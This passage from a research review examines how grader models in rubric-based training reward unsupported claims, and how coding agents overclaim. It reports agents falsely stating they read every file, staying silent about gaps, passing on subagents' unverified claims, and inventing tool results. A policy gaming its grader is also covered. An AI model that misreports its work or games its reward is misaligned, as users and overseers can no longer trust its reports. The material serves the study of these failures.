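This works only if the reader can't answer the questions without help. Suppose the medication question asked which risk rises when someone takes ibuprofen with warfarin. Even a small model may be able to answer "bleeding" unaided, so it could choose correctly after reading B. To screen for this, Fan and Yoon gave the reader each question without any answer from the policy. A question passed only if the reader picked a wrong option. If the reader picked the right one, a generator rewrote the question or its wrong options while keeping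 the fact being tested. They relaxed this rule for evaluation questions and didn't require questions to pass the screen at all on HealthBench-Hard, the 1,000-conversation subset they used for testing.

The reader also provides some protection against invented evidence, unlike the quotation rule in Wang and colleagues' regrading. If an answer made up a follow-up period, a grader could quote it, but the reader would use it and choose the wrong option. This works only for facts that someone has turned into a question. HealthBench-Hard has about four questions per conversation, so an answer can invent many details that none of them cover.

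The reader resembles the fact-by-fact checks of Fox and colleagues, but it has to use the information instead of judging whether it is there. That makes it harder to earn credit with a sentence that is only about the right topic. But a 1.7-billion-parameter model can misread a good answer, and a policy might learn to state isolated facts in forms that the model picks up easily.

### Paired prompts and reworded criteria

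Fan and Yoon also train on pairs of prompts that differ in one relevant fact. For the medication question, the second prompt might replace warfarin with a medicine that doesn't interact with ibuprofen. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, the grader scores each answer against the rubric for its prompt, and all sixteen form one group for calculating advantages. A policy that has learned to warn everyone about bleeding would be right on one prompt and wrong on the other.

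Pairing alone does little against B's sentence, which fits both prompts equally well, so the grader must still withhold credit for it. Also, if one of the prompts in a shared group is easier, its answers tend to score above the group average and gain positive advantages partly because the prompt is easier.

The last part of the method changes the rubric during training. At intervals, a model looks at the policy's recent answers and proposes clearer wording for a criterion that is ambiguous or doesn't match the task, such as changing "considers" to "asks for the patient's location". The new wording must bring the grader's verdicts closer to those of a reference panel, by more than 0.02 on at least 20 held-out cases, and a separate review must find that the requirement hasn't changed. The method also gives more weight to the kinds of error the policy often makes.

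The reworded criterion is easier to check but also narrower, so some good answers may fail it. For example, an answer that sets out the guidance for several countries has considered the patient's location, but it fails under the new wording because it doesn't ask for that location.

During training on HealthBench, this procedure revised 4,727 of 10,448 criteria at least once, and the average description grew from 40.8 to 46.3 words. The count includes any change to a criterion's wording or to the label linking it to its counterpart in the paired prompt, so it doesn't show how many criteria changed from requiring a process to requiring content.

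### Gains, ablations and a missing measurement

Fan and Yoon compare MetaRubric with GRPO and three other training algorithms, all using a static grader. In PubMedQA, the model answers yes, no or maybe based on a research abstract, so its answers can be scored without a rubric. GPT-5.5 graded the answers to HealthBench-Hard.

| Score (%) | GRPO | Best other algorithm | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
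| PubMedQA, Qwen3-4B | 72.40 | 76.60 | 78.40 |
| PubMedQA, Qwen3-8B | 70.00 | 76.60 | 76.80 |
| PubMedQA, Gemma-e2b | 51.60 | 70.80 | 72.00 |
| HealthBench-Hard accuracy, Qwen3-4B | 10.56 | 13.28 | 13.02 |
| HealthBench-Hard accuracy, Qwen3-8B | 7.15 | 9.72 | 10.34 |
| HealthBench-Hard accuracy, Gemma-e2b | 13.07 | 14.94 | 15.68 |

MetaRubric beat GRPO on PubMedQA by 6.00 to 20.40 percentage points. The largest gain, on Gemma-e2b, partly reflects a weak baseline. Plain GRPO hardly improved that model from its starting score of 48.00%, while a different algorithm with the same kind of static grader reached 70.80% (middle column). For Qwen3-8B, MetaRubric's lead over the best alternative is 0.20 points, or one question out of 500. MetaRubric still had the highest score among the training methods in 19 of 21 comparisons, though many of the margins are small.

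Fan and Yoon then removed parts of the method, using 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. In the next table, the scores for the two partial versions are the full MetaRubric method's score minus the reported losses. MMOral-OPG is a set of questions about dental X-rays.

| Training, Qwen3-4B family | HealthBench-Hard | MMOral-OPG |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| GRPO with static grader | 10.56 | 23.18 |
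| MetaRubric | 13.02 | 26.35 |
| MetaRubric without evidence checks | 11.80 | 23.76 |
| MetaRubric with wording and weights frozen | 9.85 | 21.95 |
| Retraining on the final rubric alone | 9.04 | 21.78 |

Without the evidence checks (using satisfaction alone, with no cap on overall support), the method scores 1.22 points lower on HealthBench-Hard and 2.59 lower on MMOral-OPG, so the checks do seem to help within the full method. They don't seem to be enough alone, because with the rubric frozen, the policy scores below plain GRPO on both benchmarks despite keeping the evidence checks, the reader and the paired prompts. Retraining on the finished, reworded rubric also does worse than GRPO with the original rubric. Fan and Yoon suggest that the rubric works best when it changes along with the policy's errors, so criteria suited to the end of training may reinforce the wrong behavior at the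 start.

Fan and Yoon acknowledge that these comparisons all rest on one training run per configuration. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated its medical experiments with three random seeds, and scores on HealthBench's question-specific criteria typically varied by about one point between seeds. Its models and scoring differ from Fan and Yoon's, but a loss of 1.22 points in a single run could plausibly be due to chance.

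Fan and Yoon track Vacuous Credit during their baseline runs but don't report it for policies trained with MetaRubric, the most important figure for unsupported claims. Those policies could make fewer empty statements, or they could make empty statements that the new grader counts as coverage. The nearest substitute is the reader's accuracy on the evaluation questions. On HealthBench-Hard, with Qwen3-4B as the policy, accuracy was 31.09% after GRPO and 34.93% after MetaRubric. MetaRubric's answers were therefore somewhat more informative, although the reader still failed on nearly two-thirds of the questions. Some of the improvement may come from writing in a way that suits this particular reader, because MetaRubric also rewards success with it in training.

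Higher benchmark scores can't replace the missing figure, because a method can raise them for reasons that have little to do with removing undeserved credit. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true-or-false marks with marks from 0 to 10 on medical and science questions. With GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, the 0-to-10 marks agreed less often with a majority of three stronger models in all four settings. Yet they produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, perhaps because finer marks left fewer answers tied.

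### Correct marks and a weighted sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem mainly to adding up the criteria, which can reward an answer that omits important information even when the grader accepts no empty claims. In the medication example, answer C leaves out a dangerous interaction but still gets 0.6 with perfectly accurate marks. In a rubric with thirty criteria, a policy could make up the lost points with easy advice about rest and fluids.

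The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also names a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. On the physicians' criteria, Qwen3-4B scored 26.0 after ordinary rubric training and 36.8 with ProRubric. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them gave 34.9. Training that made the answers 42% shorter gave 27.1, so length doesn't explain much of the loss.

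That is good evidence that separate scoring and adding do harm, but it doesn't rule out the grader as part of the cause. When criteria are grouped, the grader gives one verdict on the whole group. Because it has to decide whether everything is there, it may be less likely to pass an answer that only mentions the right terms. Some of the improvement could therefore come from stricter marks. A test could separate the two explanations by keeping the grader's separate verdicts and changing only the arithmetic, so that one failed criterion sets its group to zero. None of the variants brought the policy back to the 54.1 it had scored before training.

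## Graders that cannot check the answer and reward plausibility

A grader's errors are easy to count in school mathematics because every problem has a known answer. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on its own verdicts about GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. Zhou hid the correct answers from both the policy and the grader.

### A pass rate that rises without accuracy

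In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B served as both policy and grader. It wrote four answers to each training question, each with a final number and a short account of the working. It scored each answer from 0 to 1 without a reference answer, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as a pass. Zhou paired a passed answer with a failed one to the same question and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the passed answer more likely and the failed one less likely. The experiment used no rubric, but the training signal still came from a grader's unaided judgement.

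For the audit, a script checked the policy's answers to 1,319 separate test questions against the known solutions. The audit results were not used in training.

| Average of three runs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the grader passed | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |

Even if the grader passed every correct answer, it must have passed at least 64% of the wrong ones before training and at least 92% afterwards. When the reward was based on the known answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. Zhou concludes that training on the grader's verdicts causes the inflation.

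Accuracy was this low because Zhou switched off the policy's usual reasoning. The same model solves 93% of these problems when it reasons as usual. Low accuracy leaves more room for an inflated pass rate, because the gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. That share is about 80% here, while a policy that got 95% right could inflate its pass rate by at most 5 points.

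The grader's prompt told it to "solve the problem independently" and to distrust any instructions inside the answer. But it had to reply with only two scores and an explanation, in at most 256 tokens, which left little room to solve the problem.

The inflation doesn't occur in every run. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and grader, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and fell slightly in the other two, while accuracy barely changed in all five.

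Written reasoning can mislead a grader even without training. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B passed more answers to factual questions when it could read the reasoning behind them, mainly because it accepted wrong answers it had previously rejected. In 14% of the samples, a stronger grader made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct answers it had previously accepted.

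### Other graders accept the same errors

Zhou tested whether the policy had only found a quirk of Qwen3-4B by giving its answers to graders that were not used in training. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 57% of the wrong answers, up from 48% before training, and Gemma-3-12B accepted 92%, up from 76%. Qwen3-14B, which is 3.5 times the size of the policy, accepted 77%.

A panel that passed an answer only if Qwen, Llama and Gemma all accepted it let through 55% of the wrong answers in one run and 65% on average over three runs. Llama alone let through 57%, so adding the other two graders made almost no difference. In the run where the panel let through 55%, it would have let through 47% if the graders had made their mistakes independently.

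Using the panel as the training reward made it less reliable. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. Zhou gives a mathematical reason to expect this. If every grader is more likely to accept a more convincing answer, then any panel that counts their votes is too, and an answer that convinces all of them will pass under any voting rule. Real graders won't agree exactly on which answers are more convincing, but their measured errors overlap enough to make the argument credible.

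### Making the grader answer first

Zhou then changed the order in which Qwen3-4B worked as a grader.

| Instructions to the grader | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Solve the problem before scoring, and reject if uncertain | 71.9% |
| Write down your own answer, then compare | 1.2% |
| Solve the problem without seeing the policy's answer, then compare | 1.0–1.2% |

The first two figures come from 128 questions and the last from the full test set. When the grader was only told to solve the problem, it still accepted most of the wrong answers, although it could solve nearly all of the problems. Making it write "My answer:" and a number before any comparison almost eliminated the errors. When Zhou based the training reward on the grader's separate solution, the grader accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This reward prevented the inflation but didn't improve the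 policy's accuracy.

Some of the improvement may come from extra computation. In the Gemma runs, the ordinary grader had 256 tokens, while the model that solved the problems separately had 2,048 and could reason at length.

The remedy also requires a grader that can do the task. On programming problems, Zhou had graders choose among 16 programs, then compared how often they passed the chosen program with how often it passed hidden tests. Having the graders commit to their own solution first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for Qwen3-8B, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for Qwen3-1.7B because most of that model's solutions were wrong.

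So far the method has worked only where a script can match final answers or run tests, and Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work. For the question about ibuprofen and warfarin, an equivalent would be to have the grader write down the interaction before reading the answer, then check whether the answer mentions it. Answer B ("I have checked for interactions") would fail, provided the grader could identify the bleeding risk.

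Someone can also give the grader a reference answer in advance. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), the average accuracy of 11 graders rose from 72.3% with a standard prompt to 79.1% with the best reference-based method, and the smaller models gained most. An older reference-based method reached only 74.0%, so the grader also needs good instructions for using the reference. RubricHub's rubrics already draw on reference answers, but a grader that sees only a criterion such as "checks for drug interactions" gets none of that information.

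### A weak and a strong grader on the same rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much a better grader helps when the answers are open-ended. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with rubrics from RubricHub, using either GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader or GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one and keeping the other training settings the same. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the model's answers to 300 test questions in each field.

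They looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the previous check, and counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. The table lists the rates of wrong credits, weighted by points, under the graders' error rates on the untrained policy's answers.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy: medical criteria wrongly credited | 10.3% | 4.8% |
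| Untrained policy: science criteria wrongly credited | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Training: new medical credits that are wrong | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| Training: new science credits that are wrong | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |

The top two rows use a majority of the panel and cover all criteria, so they aren't directly comparable with the rows below. New credits are also more likely to be wrong than old ones because a criterion is counted only when the verdict changes from unmet to met, and an unreliable grader sometimes changes its verdict by chance. But chance doesn't easily explain a rise from 39% to 65% under an unchanged grader. By the end of the medical run, about two-thirds of the policy's new credit from GPT-4o-mini was credit that no panel member would have given.

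The policy did improve at first. The panel's score for the medical run with the weak grader rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. On HealthBench, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277. GPT-4o-mini's own score peaked at or near the end of training, so no one could have told from it that training should have stopped earlier. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem. The share of new credits that were wrong again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

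Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that they could measure without the panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how probable those answers were under the same policy without the rubric. This probability rose and fell with the panel's score in all four runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). The untrained policy scored 0.75 on the medical questions with the rubric and 0.25 without it, so it could evidently write much of the required content when told what to include.

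### What the graders wrongly credited

GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence describing the cause of each of 53,447 wrong credits across the four runs, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The examples below are invented to fit the medication question.

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion is enough | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the interaction and what to do about it. The answer gives only the interaction. |
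| Unstated content counts as stated | 34.6% | The answer says to avoid ibuprofen, and the grader infers the warning about bleeding. |
| Something related counts as the real thing | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the bleeding risk. The answer discusses side effects in general. |

The prompt included an explicit instruction to return true for a compound criterion only if the answer met every part, yet accepting answers with only one of two required elements accounts for 32.9% of all wrong credits.

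None of these types is specific to unsupported claims. A grader that credited B could have inferred the missing interaction or accepted a sentence because it was on the right topic. GPT-5.4 also had instructions to describe only the logical structure of each mistake, not its content. The shares therefore show which types of mistake can let an unsupported claim earn credit, but not how often one did.

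### Why a stronger grader leaves some of the problem

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger grader, but the mix of errors was almost the same. Training with the stronger grader can still reinforce answers that benefit from its errors.

Some of those errors may actually be the panel's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and science experts on other answers, using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1 in the two fields, within the panel members' range of 79.4 to 81.3, so it isn't obvious which is right when it disagrees with the panel. GPT-5.4, a strong model and one of the panel members, made this kind of mistake in an example from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026). It gave credit for merging similar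 software tests after seeing some that complied and overlooking others that didn't.

On ordinary answers, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5 in the same comparison with experts, only 4 to 6 points below GPT-OSS-120B. During training, however, the two graders differed sevenfold in wrong credits. A developer who chose the cheaper grader based on such a test would have underestimated the risk.

The rubric is a further limit, because even a perfect grader can only apply the criteria in it. In a sample of the medical rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something and 8.6% for avoiding errors or unwanted content. In the medical run with the strong grader, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The panel models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of questions when they could see the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answer on 78.4% when they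 could not.

The largest gain in that run was on criteria for safety disclaimers, which the policy met 25.6% of the time before training and 60.4% afterwards. Criteria that required a specific statement of fact rose from 21.1% to 33.7%. Advice to see a doctor fits nearly every medical question, so it is as reusable as B's sentence, but it does meet its criterion.

### When a claim stops being evidence

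Graders are trained on human writing, and people who write that they checked something have often done so. If graders have learned this association, accepting such a claim is a reasonable guess until training changes how often the policy makes it. The figures below are invented to illustrate the argument.

Suppose that people who did a check mention it 60% of the time, and people who didn't do it claim it 10% of the time. If a check is as likely as not to have happened, a claim raises its probability to 86%:

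$$P(\text{checked} \mid \text{claim}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.86$$

Now suppose that training rewards the claim until the policy makes it 90% of the time, whether or not it did the check. Both terms in the denominator become 0.45, and the probability falls back to 50%, so the claim no longer carries any information. A fixed grader still credits it, because training doesn't update the grader.

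| Per 100 answers, 50 of them checked | Human habits | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Claims after a real check | 30 | 45 |
| Claims without a check | 5 | 45 |
| Answers the grader credits | 35 | 90 |
| Chance that a claim is true | 86% | 50% |

Both columns have 50 real checks, but credited answers rise from 35 to 90 and undeserved credits from 5 to 45. The pass rate rises even though the work doesn't improve, as happened in Zhou's experiment. A specific finding, such as the risk of bleeding, should stay informative for longer because the policy can't attach the same one to every question, although it can still invent one.

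This account would explain why a grader can look reliable on ordinary answers but fail on answers from a policy trained against it. But it assumes the grader in effect estimates how likely a claim is to be true. A grader that only matched words would produce much the same pattern, and these experiments can't show which explanation is right.

### Echoed wording, missing quotations and the cost of checking

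Because B's sentence echoes its criterion, word matching is an obvious alternative explanation. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) offers some support for this, finding that a criterion's wording contains clues to the grader's verdict. For example, words such as "fails" and "not" appear more often in criteria that graders marked as unmet. When the researchers altered criteria so that the verdict should have flipped, it flipped in only 16.8% of cases with a Gemma grader and 32.2% with a Llama grader.

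However, most of the verdicts that failed to flip stayed at "unmet", which would deny credit to a good answer. The result shows that graders are not sensitive enough to what a criterion means, but it doesn't show that echoing the criterion earns points. The edits in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are closer to echoing a criterion, and they raised the reward only when they included a specific medical term, not just the name of the topic.

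Another possible cause is that graders don't have to show where the answer meets a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt asked the grader to explain each verdict but not to quote the answer, so a grader could justify credit by describing content it had only inferred. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models used as graders often reach correct judgments for incorrect reasons. *R-Align* measures how often this happens and finds that graders that do it more often tend to produce worse policies. That finding is a correlation, and both papers study general reward models, not rubric graders. The regraded science answers provide more direct evidence. Their scores fell by about half under instructions that required quotations, though those instructions also warned against crediting claims.

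A grader's quotation may be missing from the answer because the grader copied it badly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of automated grading for legal exams, recommends that code check every quotation but treats a failed check as a system error, never as a reason to deduct points. The regrading of the science answers instead removed the credit when a quotation was missing. Doing that in training would sometimes punish a good answer for the grader's mistake.

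Money and computing time also limit how well graders can check answers. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs required grading about a million answers, with 16 answers to each of 12,519 questions and five passes through the data. They had the grader judge all the criteria for an answer in a single reply, and they give the higher price of GPT-OSS-120B as one reason weak graders remain common. To verify a claim such as "I checked the sources", a grader would have to find and read the sources, which may take as long as the original work. In Zhou's programming test, the grader could use up to 24,576 tokens to solve a problem, the same limit the policy had for writing the program.

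If a grader solves a question without seeing the sixteen answers to it, it can use that one solution to check them all, so it needn't spend compute solving the question again for each answer. Claims about work the policy did need separate checks, because each answer may rest on different work. Compute also doesn't fully explain why graders fail to check answers. Zhou's grader could solve most of the maths problems within a couple of thousand tokens, but a simple instruction to do so had little effect.

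Graders that cannot properly check an answer have to judge it by what they can see. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared graders on a set of human ratings, and all of them agreed best with people about verbosity, the amount of detail in an answer, which is visible on the page.

### What graders do when they are unsure

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) studied another bias that turned out to depend heavily on uncertainty. Earlier experiments had found that language models comparing two answers prefer their own, even when the other is better. Roytburg and colleagues suspected that this often happened just because the graders couldn't answer the questions themselves.

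They took questions where a grader's own answer was wrong or inferior and replaced that answer with another model's equally unsuccessful one. If the grader voted for the replacement as often as for its own answer, a preference for its own writing couldn't explain its votes. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers 35.5% of its vote on average, only 0.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own 62.0%, which was 19.3 points more than it gave other models'. Over 37,448 pairs, grader uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average.

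This makes it more plausible that graders credit empty claims because they can't judge the substance. It doesn't prove it, because these graders chose between two answers without a rubric, and nobody trained a policy on their verdicts. Uncertainty alone also wouldn't teach a policy to make such claims. If an unsure grader gave credit at random, answers without B's sentence would get undeserved credit as often as answers with it, so over many groups training wouldn't favour the sentence. Training would favour it only if graders tended to credit the claim when unsure, which Roytburg and colleagues didn't test.

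## Coding agents that report reviews they did not complete

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to open and search files and run commands, often over many steps, before it writes a final report. The software around the model, called the harness, can save a trace of those tool calls and their results. An agent that writes "I read all 221 modules" makes a claim of process, much like answer B's "I have checked for interactions", but anyone with the trace can check the agent's claim by counting the modules it opened.

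*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents report work they didn't do. Its test, OverclaimBench, gives an agent files to review and compares the agent's final report with its trace. An agent overclaims if it reports an action or a level of completion that the trace contradicts, so an overclaim is false, not just unsupported. The definition doesn't depend on what the agent intended or whether its conclusions are right.

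### Five reviews with planted defects

Each of the five tasks requires a one-page brief based on many files, in which Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects.

| Task | Files | Defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
| Review of a cloud infrastructure | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
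| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch request checks permission for the first account only |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Planning a software team's next round of work | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while it fails |

The prompts ask the agent to state how it scoped its review, so an agent that doesn't mention a gap in its review has not fully answered the prompt. Nothing prevents the agent from finishing the review. The tools work, and the proofs, which are the longest set, take up only 76% of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models. Those models ran in their developers' command-line products, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code.

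For each defect, Smyth and colleagues recorded every line a reader needs to identify it. They then checked that a model reported the defect when given only the relevant files, and that it did not report the defect when they repaired it or withheld any required file.

The researchers made the reviews demanding, with large collections and scattered evidence, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The rates below therefore describe long, tedious reviews and probably overstate the problem for everyday coding work.

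### One line is enough

A script measures how much of the collection each agent read. For each file, it lists the lines that appear in no other file of the task, and it counts the file as touched once one of those lines appears in the result of a tool call. Shared lines don't count, because the agent could have seen them in another file, and neither does a file name in a directory listing.

OverclaimBench misses some false claims about how thoroughly an agent read, because it counts a review as complete if the agent saw at least one line of every file. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol wrote that it had read all 240 proofs. It had read only 57% of the lines, but the run counts as complete because it had seen part of every file. In 17.8% of all runs that met this rule, the agent read less than half of the lines.

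The rule is stricter about searches. If an agent searches a file for a word and the search returns no lines, the file still counts as untouched. An agent may have good reasons to search instead of reading everything, so what it tells the user also matters.

A grader (Claude Opus 4.8) receives the agent's final reply, its saved report and the script's list of touched and untouched files, but not the trace. If the review was incomplete, the grader decides whether the agent admitted the gap, didn't mention it or falsely claimed a complete review. It gives the last verdict only if the agent claimed to have read files in full, never touched at least one of them, and stated no qualification that excuses the gap.

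The script has already established which files the agent saw, so the grader only has to interpret the wording of the report. Smyth and colleagues had the grader judge each incomplete review eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time in 91.1% of cases. Most of the split verdicts were about whether an agent had claimed complete coverage or merely failed to mention the gap, and both count as misleading. Repeating the judgment can't reveal a mistake that the grader makes every time.

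### False claims, silence and admissions

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs. In 774 of them (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. It falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of those 774 runs (52.8%) and did not mention the gap in 213 (27.5%). Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, a combined 80.4% of the 774. In the other 152 runs, the agent admitted that its review was incomplete.

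Some of the false claims were extreme. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but wrote that it had read all of them in full. In a release check, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 modules, "not a sample", when it had left 46 unopened. It found three of the four defects, and the fourth was in a file it hadn't opened.

Omissions can be harder to judge than false claims. GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of them. Compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the agent. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 wrote in one proof review that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it named 113 unread proofs as the main gap.

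The percentages in the next table are shares of each model's incomplete reviews.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | False claim | Silence | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
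| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

Grok-4.6 made far fewer false claims than Claude Fable 5, but the two disclosed incomplete reviews equally often. A grader that penalised only explicit false claims would rate Grok as much more honest, even though its users would be no more likely to learn that a review was incomplete.

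Someone who has only the final report needs to know how often a claim of a complete review is true. The agents touched every file in 366 runs. If they claimed a complete review in all 366, true claims would make up this share of the total:

$$\frac{366}{366 + 409} \approx 0.47$$

That is an upper limit, because some agents with complete coverage described their scope without claiming to have read everything. So on these tasks, a claim of a complete review was more likely to be false than true, even though an agent only had to read one line of each file for the claim to count as true. The claim still carried some information, since only 32% of all reviews were complete.

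Agents that had read less than a tenth of the lines claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of them.

### Defects behind the claims

A false claim might do little harm if the agent had read everything important. To test this, a second grading step checked which planted defects each agent had reported.

| Review | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Every file touched | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
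| Incomplete, false claim | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Incomplete, silence | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Incomplete, admission | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file (58.2% against 32.4%). The gap might have been wider if the comparison group had read every line.

The agents that admitted their gaps missed the most defects. Many of those runs come from the proof review, where defects are especially hard to find, so the figures don't show that honest agents are worse reviewers. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence, but only 1.8% of the others, so unread files explain much of the difference. The false claim doesn't cause the misses, but it removes the user's reason to look again. A user who learns that 113 proofs are unread can have someone read them.

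A trace can show that a file's text reached the agent, but not that the agent checked it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file with a defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs the model approved the proof and restated the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change. It also wrote that every step was justified and that it had checked the argument line by line, although the faulty step was the only one without a justification. Someone has to examine the proof to refute the claim that the model checked it.

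### Claims passed on by a coordinating agent

Some agents can delegate part of a task to subagents, which are other model sessions that do the work and report back. Smyth and colleagues ran a separate experiment with three Claude and three GPT models. In 600 runs they required the agent to use subagents for substantial parts of the review, and in another 600 they forbade it. They counted a file as touched if either the coordinating agent or a subagent had seen a unique line from it.

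| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| With a false claim | 207 | 98 |
| With silence about the gap | 69 | 85 |
| With an admission | 66 | 12 |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

With delegation, the agents finished more reviews, found more defects, and wrote fewer misleading reports (183, down from 276). But they almost stopped admitting when a review was incomplete, so the share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The increase came mostly from the Claude models, where the share rose from 65% to 88%. The GPT models had rarely admitted gaps even without delegation.

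One plausible reason is that a coordinator relies on its subagents' summaries. If a subagent skips ten files and reports that it has finished, the coordinator may repeat the claim without seeing anything that contradicts it. Smyth and colleagues quote the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

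The experiment doesn't show how often this happened, because the results don't separate false claims by subagents from those by coordinators. A coordinator might also have left some files unassigned. The remaining gaps were probably smaller and easier to overlook, since the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%.

Some coordinators do report checking their subagents' findings. After six subagents had reviewed the payments service, Claude Fable 5 wrote that it had "personally re-verified" every serious finding against the source. The coverage measure doesn't test this claim about process, although someone could look in the trace for the coordinator's own file reads.

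Agents often have access to the evidence they need to catch an error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A Claude model annotated the runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but it had to cite the step or line for each event it recorded.

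### Tool results without a tool call

An unfinished review usually contains some real work, but agents can also report the result of a tool they never ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 mostly older models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools.

Under Gurram's rule, a trace is fabricated if the agent got no output from any tool but its final answer asserts an action or result that would have come from one. Empty answers, placeholders, refusals and statements of intent don't count. For example, "It is 31°C in Mumbai" is a fabrication if the agent never called the weather tool, but "I will look up the weather in Mumbai" is not.

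The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. Gurram treats these rates as lower bounds. When GPT-4.1-mini judged the traces without a tool call, it also flagged 96.4% of the cases the rule flagged, but the rule found only about two-thirds of the cases GPT-4.1-mini flagged. No human labels are available yet to settle the difference.

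Most of the fabrication came from how the harness handled the models' output. Among the proprietary models, 469 traces contained no executed tool call, and in 462 of them the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same output. The harness accepted the final answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the answer contained the result the model expected. Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, made tool calls in 93.5% of runs with a different interface, up from 61%. A high fabrication rate in this experiment therefore isn't good evidence that a model tends to deceive, although a user would still receive an invented temperature.

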